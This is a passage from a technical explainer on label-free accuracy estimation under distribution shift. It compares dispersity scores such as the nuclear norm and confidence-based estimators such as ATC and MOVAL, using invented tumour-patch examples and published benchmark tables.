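The quadratic is useful only for some numbers of classes. $\Phi$ is never smaller than $\log k$, so with 149 or more classes it always exceeds 5 and the exponential always applies. In practice, Xie and colleagues also subtract the smallest value in each row before normalising. With two classes, this turns every quadratic row into a 1 and a 0, so MaNo would be the same for every hospital.

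### Dispersity

When the test distribution shifts, the network's features for many inputs can fall into a few clusters, and the classifier then assigns most inputs to a few classes. In 2023, Deng and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the predicted class frequencies. Across the 95 corrupted test sets of ImageNet-C, this entropy had a rank correlation with accuracy above 0.95 for each of four models.

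A version of this score that Deng and colleagues used in 2025 takes the entropy of the average prediction instead:

$$H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i .$$

The entropy of the average prediction is 0.69 for the split predictions and 0 for the collapsed ones, so it detects the collapse. But it is also 0.69 for the uniform predictions, where the classifier is guessing, because their average is just as even.

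Class transport distance compares the predicted class frequencies with a reference. The idea comes from Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*. They define pseudo-label shift as the distance between the class frequencies that the classifier predicts and the true ones. If a classifier calls 84% of patches tumours when only 65% are, at least 19% of its answers must be wrong, so pseudo-label shift is a lower bound on the error. Without labels the true frequencies are unknown, and the score uses those of the source data. Let $h_j$ be the share of test inputs that the classifier assigns to class $j$ and $s_j$ the share of class $j$ in the source data. The distance is the smallest share of predictions that would have to move to another class for the two to match:

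$$\text{CTD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}|h_j - s_j| .$$

In the earlier example of a classifier with a single yes-or-no feature, half of the source patches were tumours and the classifier called 84% of patches at the new hospital tumours, so the distance is 0.34. This is larger than the true error, which was 23% under covariate shift and 12% under label shift, because tumours were more common at the new hospital than in the source data. The distance is no longer a lower bound on the error when it uses source label frequencies instead of the new hospital's true ones.

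### Confidence and dispersity together

The nuclear norm $\|P\|_*$ of a matrix $P$ is the sum of its singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $P^\top P$. When every prediction is certain, $P^\top P$ is a diagonal matrix that contains the number of inputs assigned to each class, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the square roots of these counts. Spreading the inputs over more classes makes this sum larger. The norm is $\sqrt2+\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ for the split predictions and $\sqrt4 = 2$ for the collapsed ones.

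The 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues divides the norm by the largest value it can take. The squares in each row of $P$ add up to at most 1, so the square root of the sum of all squared entries, the Frobenius norm, is at most $\sqrt n$. The nuclear norm is at most $\sqrt{\min(n,k)}$ times the Frobenius norm. This gives

$$\text{normalized nuclear norm} = \frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}} .$$

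With four inputs and two classes, the denominator is $\sqrt8 = 2.83$, so the split predictions score 1.0 and the collapsed ones 0.71. The uniform matrix has a single nonzero singular value, $\sqrt{8\times0.25} = 1.41$, and scores 0.5. The score falls when individual predictions become less certain and also when the predictions concentrate in one class. It can fall further with more classes. With $k$ classes and at least $k$ inputs, completely collapsed predictions score $1/\sqrt k$ and uniform predictions score $1/k$. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, these scores are 0.03 and 0.001.

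Information maximization combines two quantities that have already appeared, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the predictions:

$$\text{IM} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i).$$

The score is high when the classifier is confident on each example and its predictions, averaged over the test set, are spread evenly across the classes. It is 0 both when the classifier confidently puts every example in the same class and when it gives every class equal probability on every example, so it does not distinguish between these two cases.

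Confidence optimal transport, also from Lu and colleagues, estimates the error directly. It assigns a class $a(i)$ to every test input so that each class receives the same share of inputs as in the source data, and among all such assignments it finds the cheapest:

$$\text{COT} = \min_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-P_{i,a(i)}\big).$$

If each input could take its most probable class, the estimated error would be one minus the average confidence. The constraint on class shares can only raise the cost, so the estimate is never lower than that. For the collapsed predictions, two of the four patches have to become "normal" at a cost of 1 each, so the estimated error is 50%. Lu and colleagues proved that if the class frequencies have not changed, the estimate is at least half the pseudo-label shift, however badly calibrated the classifier is. The 2025 comparison by Deng and colleagues uses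 equal class shares as the reference, which matches the source shares only when the source data are balanced.

SoftmaxCorr measures how closely the matrix $C = P^\top P/n$ resembles an ideal one. The ideal matrix $R$ has the expected class frequencies on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$\text{SoftmaxCorr} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}R_{ij}}{\|C\|_F\,\|R\|_F}.$$

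Fully confident predictions put all of $C$ on the diagonal, and predictions that are well spread across the classes make the diagonal match $R$. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed the score to rank many models on one test set, in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking Across Diverse Test Conditions?* They take the class frequencies from a large vision-language model, which classifies the same unlabeled images by matching them to the class names. SoftmaxCorr therefore depends on that model's predictions as well as the classifier's.

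The table shows the scores for the four patches, using equal class frequencies as the reference where a score needs one. It omits energy, which cannot be computed from the probabilities alone.

| Score | Split | Collapsed | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average negative entropy | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| MaNo | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
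| Class transport distance | 0 | 0.5 | depends on how ties are broken |
| Normalized nuclear norm | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Information maximization | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Now suppose that all four patches are tumours. The collapsed predictions are 100% accurate and the split ones 50%, but the nuclear norm is still 0.71 for the first matrix and 1.0 for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Every other score with a dispersity component does the same, except that SoftmaxCorr would give the right order if the vision-language model classified all the patches as tumours. In 2025 tests, Deng and colleagues found that scores of this kind became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others.

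Predictions can also be certain, well spread and wrong. If the classifier called the two tumours normal and the two normal patches tumours, its accuracy would be 0%, but every score would be the same as for the split predictions. Something close to this happens with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Deng and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often misclassify these images with high confidence, which gives the predictions a high nuclear norm.

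### Twelve scores compared

In October 2025 Deng and colleagues compared twelve scores on the same models and test sets. Ten of them are the scores above, without meta-distribution energy. The other two, average thresholded confidence and difference of confidences, also use labeled source data. The comparison had four parts:

- CIFAR-10, with three networks and 95 corrupted test sets.
- CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with three networks and 95 corrupted test sets.
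- ImageNet-C, with five models and 95 corrupted test sets. Two of the five were versions of CLIP, a vision-language model used without further training.
- ImageNet-3D, with the same five models and 30 test sets. Its corruptions, such as fog or blur that depends on distance, use the three-dimensional layout of the scene.

For each model, they computed the $R^2$ between score and accuracy across the test sets, and they report an average of 0.984 for the nuclear norm and 0.863 for average confidence. Several of their averages do not match their values for the individual models. For example, those values average 0.873 for average confidence. The averages in this table are therefore recomputed from the individual values, and the last column weights the four parts equally.

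| Score | CIFAR-10 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.891 | 0.772 | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.873 |
| Average negative entropy | 0.888 | 0.769 | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.851 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.985 | 0.877 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.874 | 0.953 | 0.869 |
| Average energy | 0.884 | 0.796 | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.771 |
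| MaNo | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.935 | 0.882 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.952 | 0.641 | 0.873 | 0.851 | 0.829 |
| Class transport distance | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.931 | 0.875 | 0.935 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.862 | 0.788 | 0.886 |
| Information maximization | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.875 | 0.959 | 0.944 |

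The recomputed averages weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Deng and colleagues report an overall value of 0.914 for the entropy of the average prediction, which would rank it above every confidence score. The values for the individual models average 0.829, which ranks it below every confidence score except average energy. Class transport distance still ranks above the confidence scores, so dispersity alone can be informative, but the result depends on how one measures dispersity.

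The values for individual models show how much the averages hide.

| Test sets | Model | Average confidence | Average energy | Class transport distance | Nuclear norm | Confidence optimal transport | Information maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.924 | 0.944 | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | RepVGG-A0 | 0.817 | 0.753 | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
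| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 0.932 | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 | 0.861 | 0.780 | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-101 | 0.533 | 0.797 | 0.966 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 0.940 |
| CUB-200 | PMG | 0.923 | 0.812 | 0.978 | 0.990 | 0.944 | 0.966 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT | 0.970 | 0.670 | 0.868 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-C | DenseNet | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
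| ImageNet-C | ConvNeXt | 0.543 | 0.269 | 0.918 | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.449 |
| ImageNet-C | CLIP-ViT-B | 0.930 | 0.883 | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| ImageNet-C | CLIP-ConvNeXt | 0.964 | 0.758 | 0.927 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet-3D | ViT | 0.983 | 0.081 | 0.821 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| ImageNet-3D | DenseNet | 0.972 | 0.807 | 0.881 | 0.977 | 0.971 | 0.963 |
| ImageNet-3D | ConvNeXt | 0.969 | 0.794 | 0.791 | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.962 |
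| ImageNet-3D | CLIP-ViT-B | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.943 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet-3D | CLIP-ConvNeXt | 0.914 | 0.857 | 0.941 | 0.970 | 0.962 | 0.938 |

The nuclear norm never falls below 0.964, though it is not the best score in every row. The confidence scores vary much more. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, average confidence is only 0.543 on ImageNet-C, and average negative entropy, thresholded confidence and MaNo are all between 0.35 and 0.41. Information maximization drops too, presumably because half of its formula is an average entropy. Average confidence reaches 0.969 for the same network on ImageNet-3D, so neither the network nor the score alone explains the low values on ImageNet-C.

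The scaling of the logits may explain part of this drop, since it can evidently make a large difference to how well a score tracks accuracy. Deng and colleagues (2023) found that dividing the logits by a temperature between 0.2 and 0.45 before applying softmax helped every method they tried. They used a temperature of 0.4 throughout, and average confidence then had an $R^2$ of 0.894 for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C.

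ImageNet-3D is also the only part of the comparison where another score beat the nuclear norm. Thresholded confidence did so for all five models, averaging 0.985 against the nuclear norm's 0.975.

The nuclear norm did less well in other tests. Xie and colleagues tested natural shifts, including PACS, which shows the same seven classes as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average $R^2$ on PACS was 0.891 for MaNo, 0.609 for the nuclear norm, 0.437 for average confidence and 0.045 for meta-distribution energy. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in several styles, MaNo scored 0.854 and the nuclear norm 0.730. MaNo's advantage came mostly from how it normalises the logits. When Xie and colleagues applied the same normalisation before taking the nuclear norm, its $R^2$ for one network on PACS rose from 0.609 to 0.851, slightly above MaNo's 0.827. Yu and colleagues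 also benchmarked ten methods, including the nuclear norm, MaNo and confidence optimal transport, and found that most did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

As with the five invented hospitals, these $R^2$ values measure linear association, not error in accuracy points. Each line was fitted to the true accuracies of the same test sets used to compute its $R^2$. Deng and colleagues also put both quantities on a probit scale, which stretches the range near 0% and 100%, so their straight lines would curve if plotted in percentage points.

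The size of the errors also depends on how much true accuracy varies across the test sets. If true accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points, an $R^2$ of 0.984 would mean a typical error of 2.5 points around the fitted line, and an $R^2$ of 0.863 would mean 7.4 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the same two values would mean typical errors of 0.6 and 1.9 points. A score with a lower $R^2$ on one collection of test sets can therefore have smaller errors than a score with a higher $R^2$ on another.

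Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, directly measured the error of accuracy estimates on 18 test collections with synthetic and natural shifts. The best existing method they tested, a variant of confidence optimal transport that adds a threshold, was off by 6.72 points on average. Their own method, which uses a second model, was off by 6.53. They did not test the nuclear norm.

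## Accuracy estimates calibrated on source data alone

A score that tracks accuracy closely still needs a fitted line to convert it to percentage points. Average confidence, average confidence after temperature scaling, difference of confidences, and average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimate accuracy in percentage points directly, using only labels from a held-out source validation set. Each relies on a different property of the classifier's confidence staying the same on new data.

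An invented example shows how much their estimates can differ. A classifier classifies eight of ten source inputs correctly and is then run on ten unlabeled test inputs.

| Inputs | Confidences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Source (8 of 10 right) | .99 .98 .97 .95 .92 .90 .85 .80 .70 .60 | 86.6% |
| Test (no labels) | .99 .95 .90 .85 .78 .72 .70 .65 .60 .55 | 76.9% |

### Average confidence

Average confidence estimates accuracy as the mean of the test confidences, which is 76.9%. This estimate is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the test data. However, the classifier's average confidence on the source data is 6.6 points above its accuracy, which suggests that it isn't calibrated on the test data either.

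Such overconfidence is common. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the calibration of neural networks had worsened even as their classification error fell, and that model capacity, normalisation and regularisation all strongly affected calibration.

Even good calibration on source data would not guarantee accurate estimates on other test sets. According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, average confidence and ATC both require covariate shift, but covariate shift alone is not enough. Suppose that half of the source patches with 80% confidence are pale and half are dark, and that the classifier is right on 95% of the pale ones and 65% of the dark ones. Its accuracy on these patches is then 80%, which matches its confidence. At a hospital where every patch is dark,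 its accuracy on patches with 80% confidence is only 65%, even though the patches' labels are unchanged.

Average confidence is exact under covariate shift if the classifier reports the true source probability for each input. The earlier classifier with one yes-or-no feature would report 75% confidence when the feature is present and 87.5% when it is absent. At the new hospital its average confidence would be 77%, which equals its accuracy under covariate shift but is 11 points too low under label shift. Concept shift is worse, because a classifier can stay confident in answers that a change in the labels has made wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on risk decision systems whose correct labels arrive late, lists this as a blind spot of confidence-based monitoring.

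### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the overconfidence visible on source data by dividing every logit by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$q_i = \max_j \frac{e^{z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_{il}/T}} .$$

With logits of 2 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 88% to 73%. The largest logit stays the largest, so the classifier's predictions and accuracy do not change.

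Choosing $T$ requires labeled data. The usual method, described in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), chooses the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of $-\log$ of the probability given to each correct class. In their work on hospitals without annotators, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues instead choose the $T$ that makes average confidence on the validation set equal to accuracy there. In the invented example, this would lower the average source confidence from 86.6% to 80%. The estimate for a new dataset is then the average of its rescaled confidences.

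The size of the correction depends on the confidence. In a two-class problem, a temperature of 2 lowers 99% to 91%, 90% to 75%, and 60% to 55%. Temperature scaling can therefore lower the estimate more on a test set where most confidences are near 90% than on one where most are near 99%. But $T$ is fitted on source data and may not suit a new hospital. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) cites a large evaluation in which calibration methods seldom kept confidence and accuracy aligned under distribution shift.

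### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues proposed using the change in average confidence instead of its level. Write $\text{AC}_S$ and $\text{AC}_T$ for average confidence on source and test data, and $a_S$ for source accuracy. Difference of confidences subtracts the fall in confidence from the source accuracy:

$$\hat a = a_S - (\text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T) .$$

In the example, this gives $80 - (86.6 - 76.9) = 70.3\%$. If a test set contains only some of the source classes, Guillory and colleagues compute both averages over the shared classes, so the missing classes do not affect the difference.

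Rearranging the formula shows what it assumes:

$$\hat a = \text{AC}_T - (\text{AC}_S - a_S) .$$

The term in brackets is the classifier's overconfidence on source data, here 6.6 points, which the method subtracts from its average confidence on every test set. If temperature scaling has already made source confidence equal to source accuracy, the term is zero, and difference of confidences gives the same estimate as average confidence.

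In the five invented hospitals, overconfidence grows with the shift, because accuracy falls two points for every point that confidence falls. A source dataset on the same line could have 97.5% confidence and 95% accuracy, an overconfidence of 2.5 points. Subtracting 2.5 points from each hospital's confidence gives an estimate of 92.5% for hospital A, whose true accuracy is 90%, and 72.5% for hospital E, whose true accuracy is 50%. This correction lowers the MAE only from 15 points to 12.5. Guillory and colleagues got their best results by fitting a line between the fall in confidence and the fall in accuracy, which requires labels from other shifts.

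Without the fitted line, difference of confidences was still more accurate than average confidence. Guillory and colleagues tested twelve ImageNet networks on six natural shifts, including video frames, sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. Assuming no drop in accuracy gave an MAE of 23 points. Average confidence reduced this to 9.2 and difference of confidences to 7.2. On ImageNet-A, which contains real photographs chosen to make ImageNet classifiers fail, average confidence was off by 47.6 points, and difference of confidences did no better.

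### Average thresholded confidence

ATC, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, counts test inputs instead of averaging their confidences. It has three steps.

1. Compute a score for every validation input, such as its confidence or its negative entropy.
2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the share of validation inputs scoring below $t$ equals the classifier's validation error.
3. Report the share of test inputs that score at least $t$ as the estimated accuracy.

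In the example the validation error is 20%, so two of the ten source inputs must fall below the threshold. A threshold of .75 does this. Five of the ten test inputs are above .75, so the estimated accuracy is 50%.

ATC's estimate is 20 to 27 points lower than the other two because a small loss of confidence can push an input's score across the threshold. If the confidence in one input falls from .80 to .70 and crosses the threshold, the estimated number of correct inputs falls by one under ATC but only by a tenth under average confidence. The impossibility result explains why no calculation on the unlabeled inputs can show which of the three estimates is right.

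Ten source inputs are also too few to determine the threshold precisely. Two of their scores fall below any threshold between .70 and .80, but a threshold of .71 would give an accuracy estimate of 60% and one of .79 would give 40%. With thousands of inputs, the scores lie much closer together, which narrows the range of possible thresholds. Garg and colleagues proved that on new data from the source distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of ATC is at most $2\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of validation inputs. For 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 3.0 points, but it doesn't apply to shifted data.

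The classifier's correct answers do not have to be the ones above the threshold. Suppose its two source errors were the inputs with confidences of .92 and .60. Then one wrong answer is above .75, and one right answer, at .70, is below it. The two cancel, and the count is still eight. In general,

$$\text{estimate} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{above } t,\ \text{wrong}) - P(\text{below } t,\ \text{right}) .$$

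The second step makes these two shares equal on source data. ATC's estimate is accurate on a new dataset if they are also equal there, even if both are larger.

Maaz, Qiao and colleagues proved in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that ATC's estimate depends on a score only through how it ranks the inputs. With two classes, confidence, negative entropy and most other common scores rank inputs identically, so they give the same estimate. Temperature scaling doesn't change a two-class ranking, so doubling every logit of a two-class tumour classifier would raise its average confidence but leave its ATC estimate unchanged.

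With three or more classes, the choice of score can matter because confidence and entropy no longer always rank inputs in the same order. Maaz and colleagues tried six scores on three text datasets with up to 77 classes. On average, the scores' errors differed by about a tenth of a point, and they recommended plain confidence because it is the fastest to compute. But on the first 11 classes of a set of banking queries, the error ranged from 5.3 to 12.3 points depending on the score. On the first 24 classes, every score was off by more than 16 points, although the test queries came from the same dataset as the training queries.

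### The 2022 tests

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with the other estimators on images, product reviews and online comments. They trained standard networks on each source dataset with four random seeds, fitted a temperature on the source validation data, and measured the MAE over groups of shifted test sets. The table gives some of their results. ATC uses negative entropy here, and every column except the first uses temperature-scaled probabilities.

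| Test sets | Average confidence, unscaled | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic shifts | 24.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic shifts | 16.5 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
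| Toxic comments, by group mentioned | 16.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| BREEDS Entity-13, same subgroups | 25.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| BREEDS Entity-13, new subgroups | 38.3 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26, same subgroups | 26.4 | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 41.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

The best-known result is an MAE of 0.80 points on the natural shifts of ImageNet, where the other estimators were off by about 6 points. It is an average over only four test sets, three of them new collections of photographs that imitate the original ImageNet test set and the fourth a set of sketches. With a second network, the error was 0.73 points.

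Temperature scaling reduced the error of average confidence in every row, by as much as 20 points on the satellite images. After scaling, average confidence and difference of confidences nearly agree, as expected from the algebra, except on the satellite images, where average confidence varied greatly between the four training runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Temperature scaling did not always help ATC, and on the synthetic shifts of ImageNet it raised ATC's error from 2.6 points to 4.9.

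Every method did worse on BREEDS. ATC was still the best estimator on the new subgroups, but an error of 18 points is too large for a hospital that must decide whether a classifier is good enough. The classifier plausibly makes many confident mistakes on unfamiliar subgroups, and ATC counts these as correct. That would fit Rosenfeld and Garg's later finding that ATC usually overestimates accuracy.

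### Why the threshold can stay valid

To explain why one threshold works on so many shifts, Garg and colleagues analysed a model with two features. The reliable feature always identifies the class. The spurious feature usually goes with the class in the source data but does not determine it.

The following numbers are invented. The reliable feature $x$ is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 for tumour patches and between −1.1 and −0.1 for normal ones. The spurious feature $s$ is the tint of the slide, 1 for reddish and −1 for bluish. In the source data, 80% of patches have the matching tint, which is reddish for tumours and bluish for normal tissue. The classifier computes

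$$m = x + 0.4\,s,$$

answers "tumour" when $m$ is positive, and is more confident the further $m$ is from zero. It could ignore the tint and make no mistakes. Earlier work that Garg and colleagues cite shows that training on limited data usually gives the spurious feature some weight anyway.

When the tint matches, it moves $m$ toward the correct side of zero. Every such patch has an $m$ at least 0.5 from zero, and the classifier is always right. When the tint does not match, it moves $m$ the other way. If values on the correct side of zero count as positive, $m$ is then spread evenly from −0.3 to 0.7, so the classifier is wrong on 30% of these patches. The tint matches on 80% of source patches, so source accuracy is $80 + 20 \times 0.7 = 94\%$.

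ATC therefore sets its threshold so that 6% of the source patches fall below it. These are all patches with the wrong tint, since the others are too far from zero, and they make up 30% of the wrong-tint group. The threshold is a distance of 0.15 from zero, because the band from −0.15 to 0.15 covers 30% of that group's range. Errors between −0.3 and −0.15 lie above the threshold, and an equal number of right answers, between 0 and 0.15, lie below it.

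At a new hospital the tint might match in only 30% of patches. True accuracy is then $30 + 70 \times 0.7 = 79\%$. 30% of the mismatched patches, or 21% of all patches, fall below ATC's threshold, so ATC also estimates 79%. Within each group, the share of patches below the threshold equals the error rate, so the estimate is right for any mixture of the groups.

Garg and colleagues proved this for every classifier of this form that gives the reliable feature a positive weight. The guarantee depends on how many mismatched patches the validation set contains, because only these show where the classifier errs. With 10,000 validation patches, a fifth of them mismatched, their bound on the estimation error is about 5 points, with 95% probability. In their simulation, average confidence and difference of confidences failed on the same shifts because the classifier was poorly calibrated.

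The argument fails if the patches change within a group. Suppose tumours and normal tissue at the new hospital are both less distinct, so that the reliable feature extends only 0.5 from zero instead of 1.1. For mismatched patches, $m$ then runs from −0.3 to 0.1. The classifier is wrong on 75% of them, but only the 62.5% between −0.15 and 0.1 fall below the threshold. If half of all patches are mismatched, true accuracy is 62.5%, and ATC estimates 68.8%. The narrower range leaves fewer correct predictions below the threshold, so they no longer balance the errors above it.

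Garg and colleagues describe the overestimate as a general effect of narrowing the range. In this example, it appears only when the range ends below 0.55 and so cuts into the band around zero. A milder narrowing causes no overestimate because it raises the share of errors and the share of patches below the threshold by the same factor. Their more general condition for an accurate estimate is that the number of wrong answers above the threshold still equals the number of right answers below it after the shift. Checking this requires test labels.

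### One correction for each class

Temperature scaling, difference of confidences and ATC each apply one number to every prediction. This is a problem when some classes are much rarer than others, as in most medical data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues note that networks trained on such data often mistake the rare class for the common one but seldom do the reverse. They are therefore overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident when they predict the rare one.

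Suppose a classifier labels 90% of source patches normal, with an average confidence of 96%, and 10% tumour, with an average confidence of 80%. It is right on 90% of each group. Average confidence is 94.4% and accuracy is 90%, so difference of confidences subtracts 4.4 points from the average confidence on any new test set. At another hospital, the classifier labels half the patches tumour, but its average confidence and accuracy within each group stay the same. Average confidence falls to 88%, so the estimate is 83.6%, although accuracy is still 90%. Subtracting 6 points from the confidence of "normal" predictions and adding 10 to that of "tumour" predictions gives the correct accuracy at both hospitals.

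MOVAL, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, makes this kind of correction. It groups the validation inputs by the class that the classifier predicts and fits a separate temperature, difference or threshold for each group. For difference of confidences, the correction for class $j$ is

$$d_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i = j} q_i - \alpha_j ,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted class of input $i$, $N_j$ is the number of validation inputs predicted as class $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the share of them that are right. The temperatures and thresholds follow the same rule, with the estimated accuracy of each group set equal to its true accuracy on the validation set. MOVAL can also apply a class's temperature first and then its threshold.

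Earlier methods had also fitted several temperatures. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a 2021 method that has one temperature per class. But according to Li and colleagues, earlier class-dependent methods minimised one calibration loss over the whole validation set, which does not make each class's confidence match its own accuracy.

Li and colleagues evaluated MOVAL on six tasks, three of them classification, in 6,572 test settings. For two of the classification tasks, they removed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest, and tested on 95 corruptions of each dataset. For the third, they trained a classifier on one collection of skin-lesion images and tested it on seven collections from other institutions. The table gives the MAE of the accuracy estimates when confidence is the score,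 with one correction for all classes and with one for each class.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one | CIFAR-10, per class | CIFAR-100, one | CIFAR-100, per class | Skin lesions, one | Skin lesions, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, uncorrected | 32.6 | – | 46.7 | – | 20.8 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.7 | 10.9 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 15.3 | 15.1 |
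| ATC | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 |

Separate corrections improved both versions of ATC on every task, most of all on the skin lesions. They improved difference of confidences by less than a point and made temperature scaling slightly worse on two of the three tasks.

Li and colleagues also report the average error over all 197 classification shifts for each of four scores. It fell from 4.38 to 3.50 points for ATC, from 4.45 to 2.93 for temperature scaling followed by ATC, from 7.33 to 7.06 for temperature scaling alone, and from 10.40 to 9.76 for difference of confidences. Of the 197 shifts, 190 are CIFAR corruptions, so these averages provide little evidence about new hospitals.

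The final version of MOVAL averages the corrected probabilities of three methods. Its error in estimating accuracy was 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method, and its error on the skin lesions was 3.9 points. Li and colleagues picked a different combination of methods for each task and performance measure, which may account for part of the advantage. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling followed by ATC with separate corrections had a lower error than the ensemble, 2.2 points against 2.5.

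MOVAL also estimates measures that are more informative than accuracy when a class is rare. Sensitivity is the share of real tumours that the classifier finds, precision is the share of its "tumour" answers that are right, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Replacing each unknown label with the corrected probability $\hat p_{ij}$ gives, for sensitivity,

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i=j}\hat p_{ij}}{\sum_i \hat p_{ij}} .$$

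The numerator estimates how many members of class $j$ the classifier has found, and the denominator estimates how many there are.

These estimates were much less accurate. On the classification tasks, the ensemble's error was 14.8 points for F1, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision. Each error was smaller than the best existing method's, but a precision estimate that is off by 24 points has little practical use. Li and colleagues advise treating the precision estimate as a rough indication when the class is very rare or its frequency has changed.

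The other three tasks were segmentation tasks, in which a network assigns a class to every point of a medical scan. The ensemble cut the error in estimating F1 from 7.05 points to 3.44 on two-dimensional heart scans, and from 16.13 to 7.74 on three-dimensional scans of the prostate and brain. For sensitivity on the heart scans, it was no better than existing methods, with an error of 3.09 against 3.07. It was the best method in 7 of the 11 combinations of task type and measure.

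Brain lesions produced the worst result. The ensemble's error in estimating F1 was 2.1 points on 83 synthetic alterations of the scans, but 25.5 points on scans from 12 other real scanners. One class-specific method had a lower error on the real scanners, 16.8 points. On the prostate scans, the ensemble was off by less than 2 points on both kinds of shift.

Separate corrections do not remove the difficulty of label shift, although Li and colleagues describe their method as fairly robust to it. The share of "tumour" predictions that are correct depends on how common tumours are. In the example with one yes-or-no feature, it rose from 75% to 96% when tumours became more frequent. Li and colleagues tested an extreme case by keeping only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes in the test set. Separate corrections reduced the error from 27.0 points to 21.7.

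MOVAL needs about 60 labeled validation examples per class for stable results, and classes with fewer can share a correction. Li and colleagues designed it for changes of scanner, imaging protocol or site. They recommend that labels mean the same thing in the source and target data, that patients come from similar populations, and that class frequencies are similar. A hospital that has only bought a new scanner may well meet these conditions, but one whose patients are much older than those in the source data would not, and it may not be able to detect the problem from its unlabeled scans.

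## Accuracy estimates calibrated on labeled data from other shifts

Methods that use only source labels all assume something about how confidence and accuracy change together on new data. If other shifted datasets with labels exist, one can measure that relationship instead.

The five invented hospitals show what this can gain. Suppose the classifier's average confidence on source data is 97% and its accuracy there is 94%. Difference of confidences then subtracts 3 points from the average confidence at every hospital, which leaves an MAE of 12 points. Labels from any two of the hospitals would remove this error, because they fix the line

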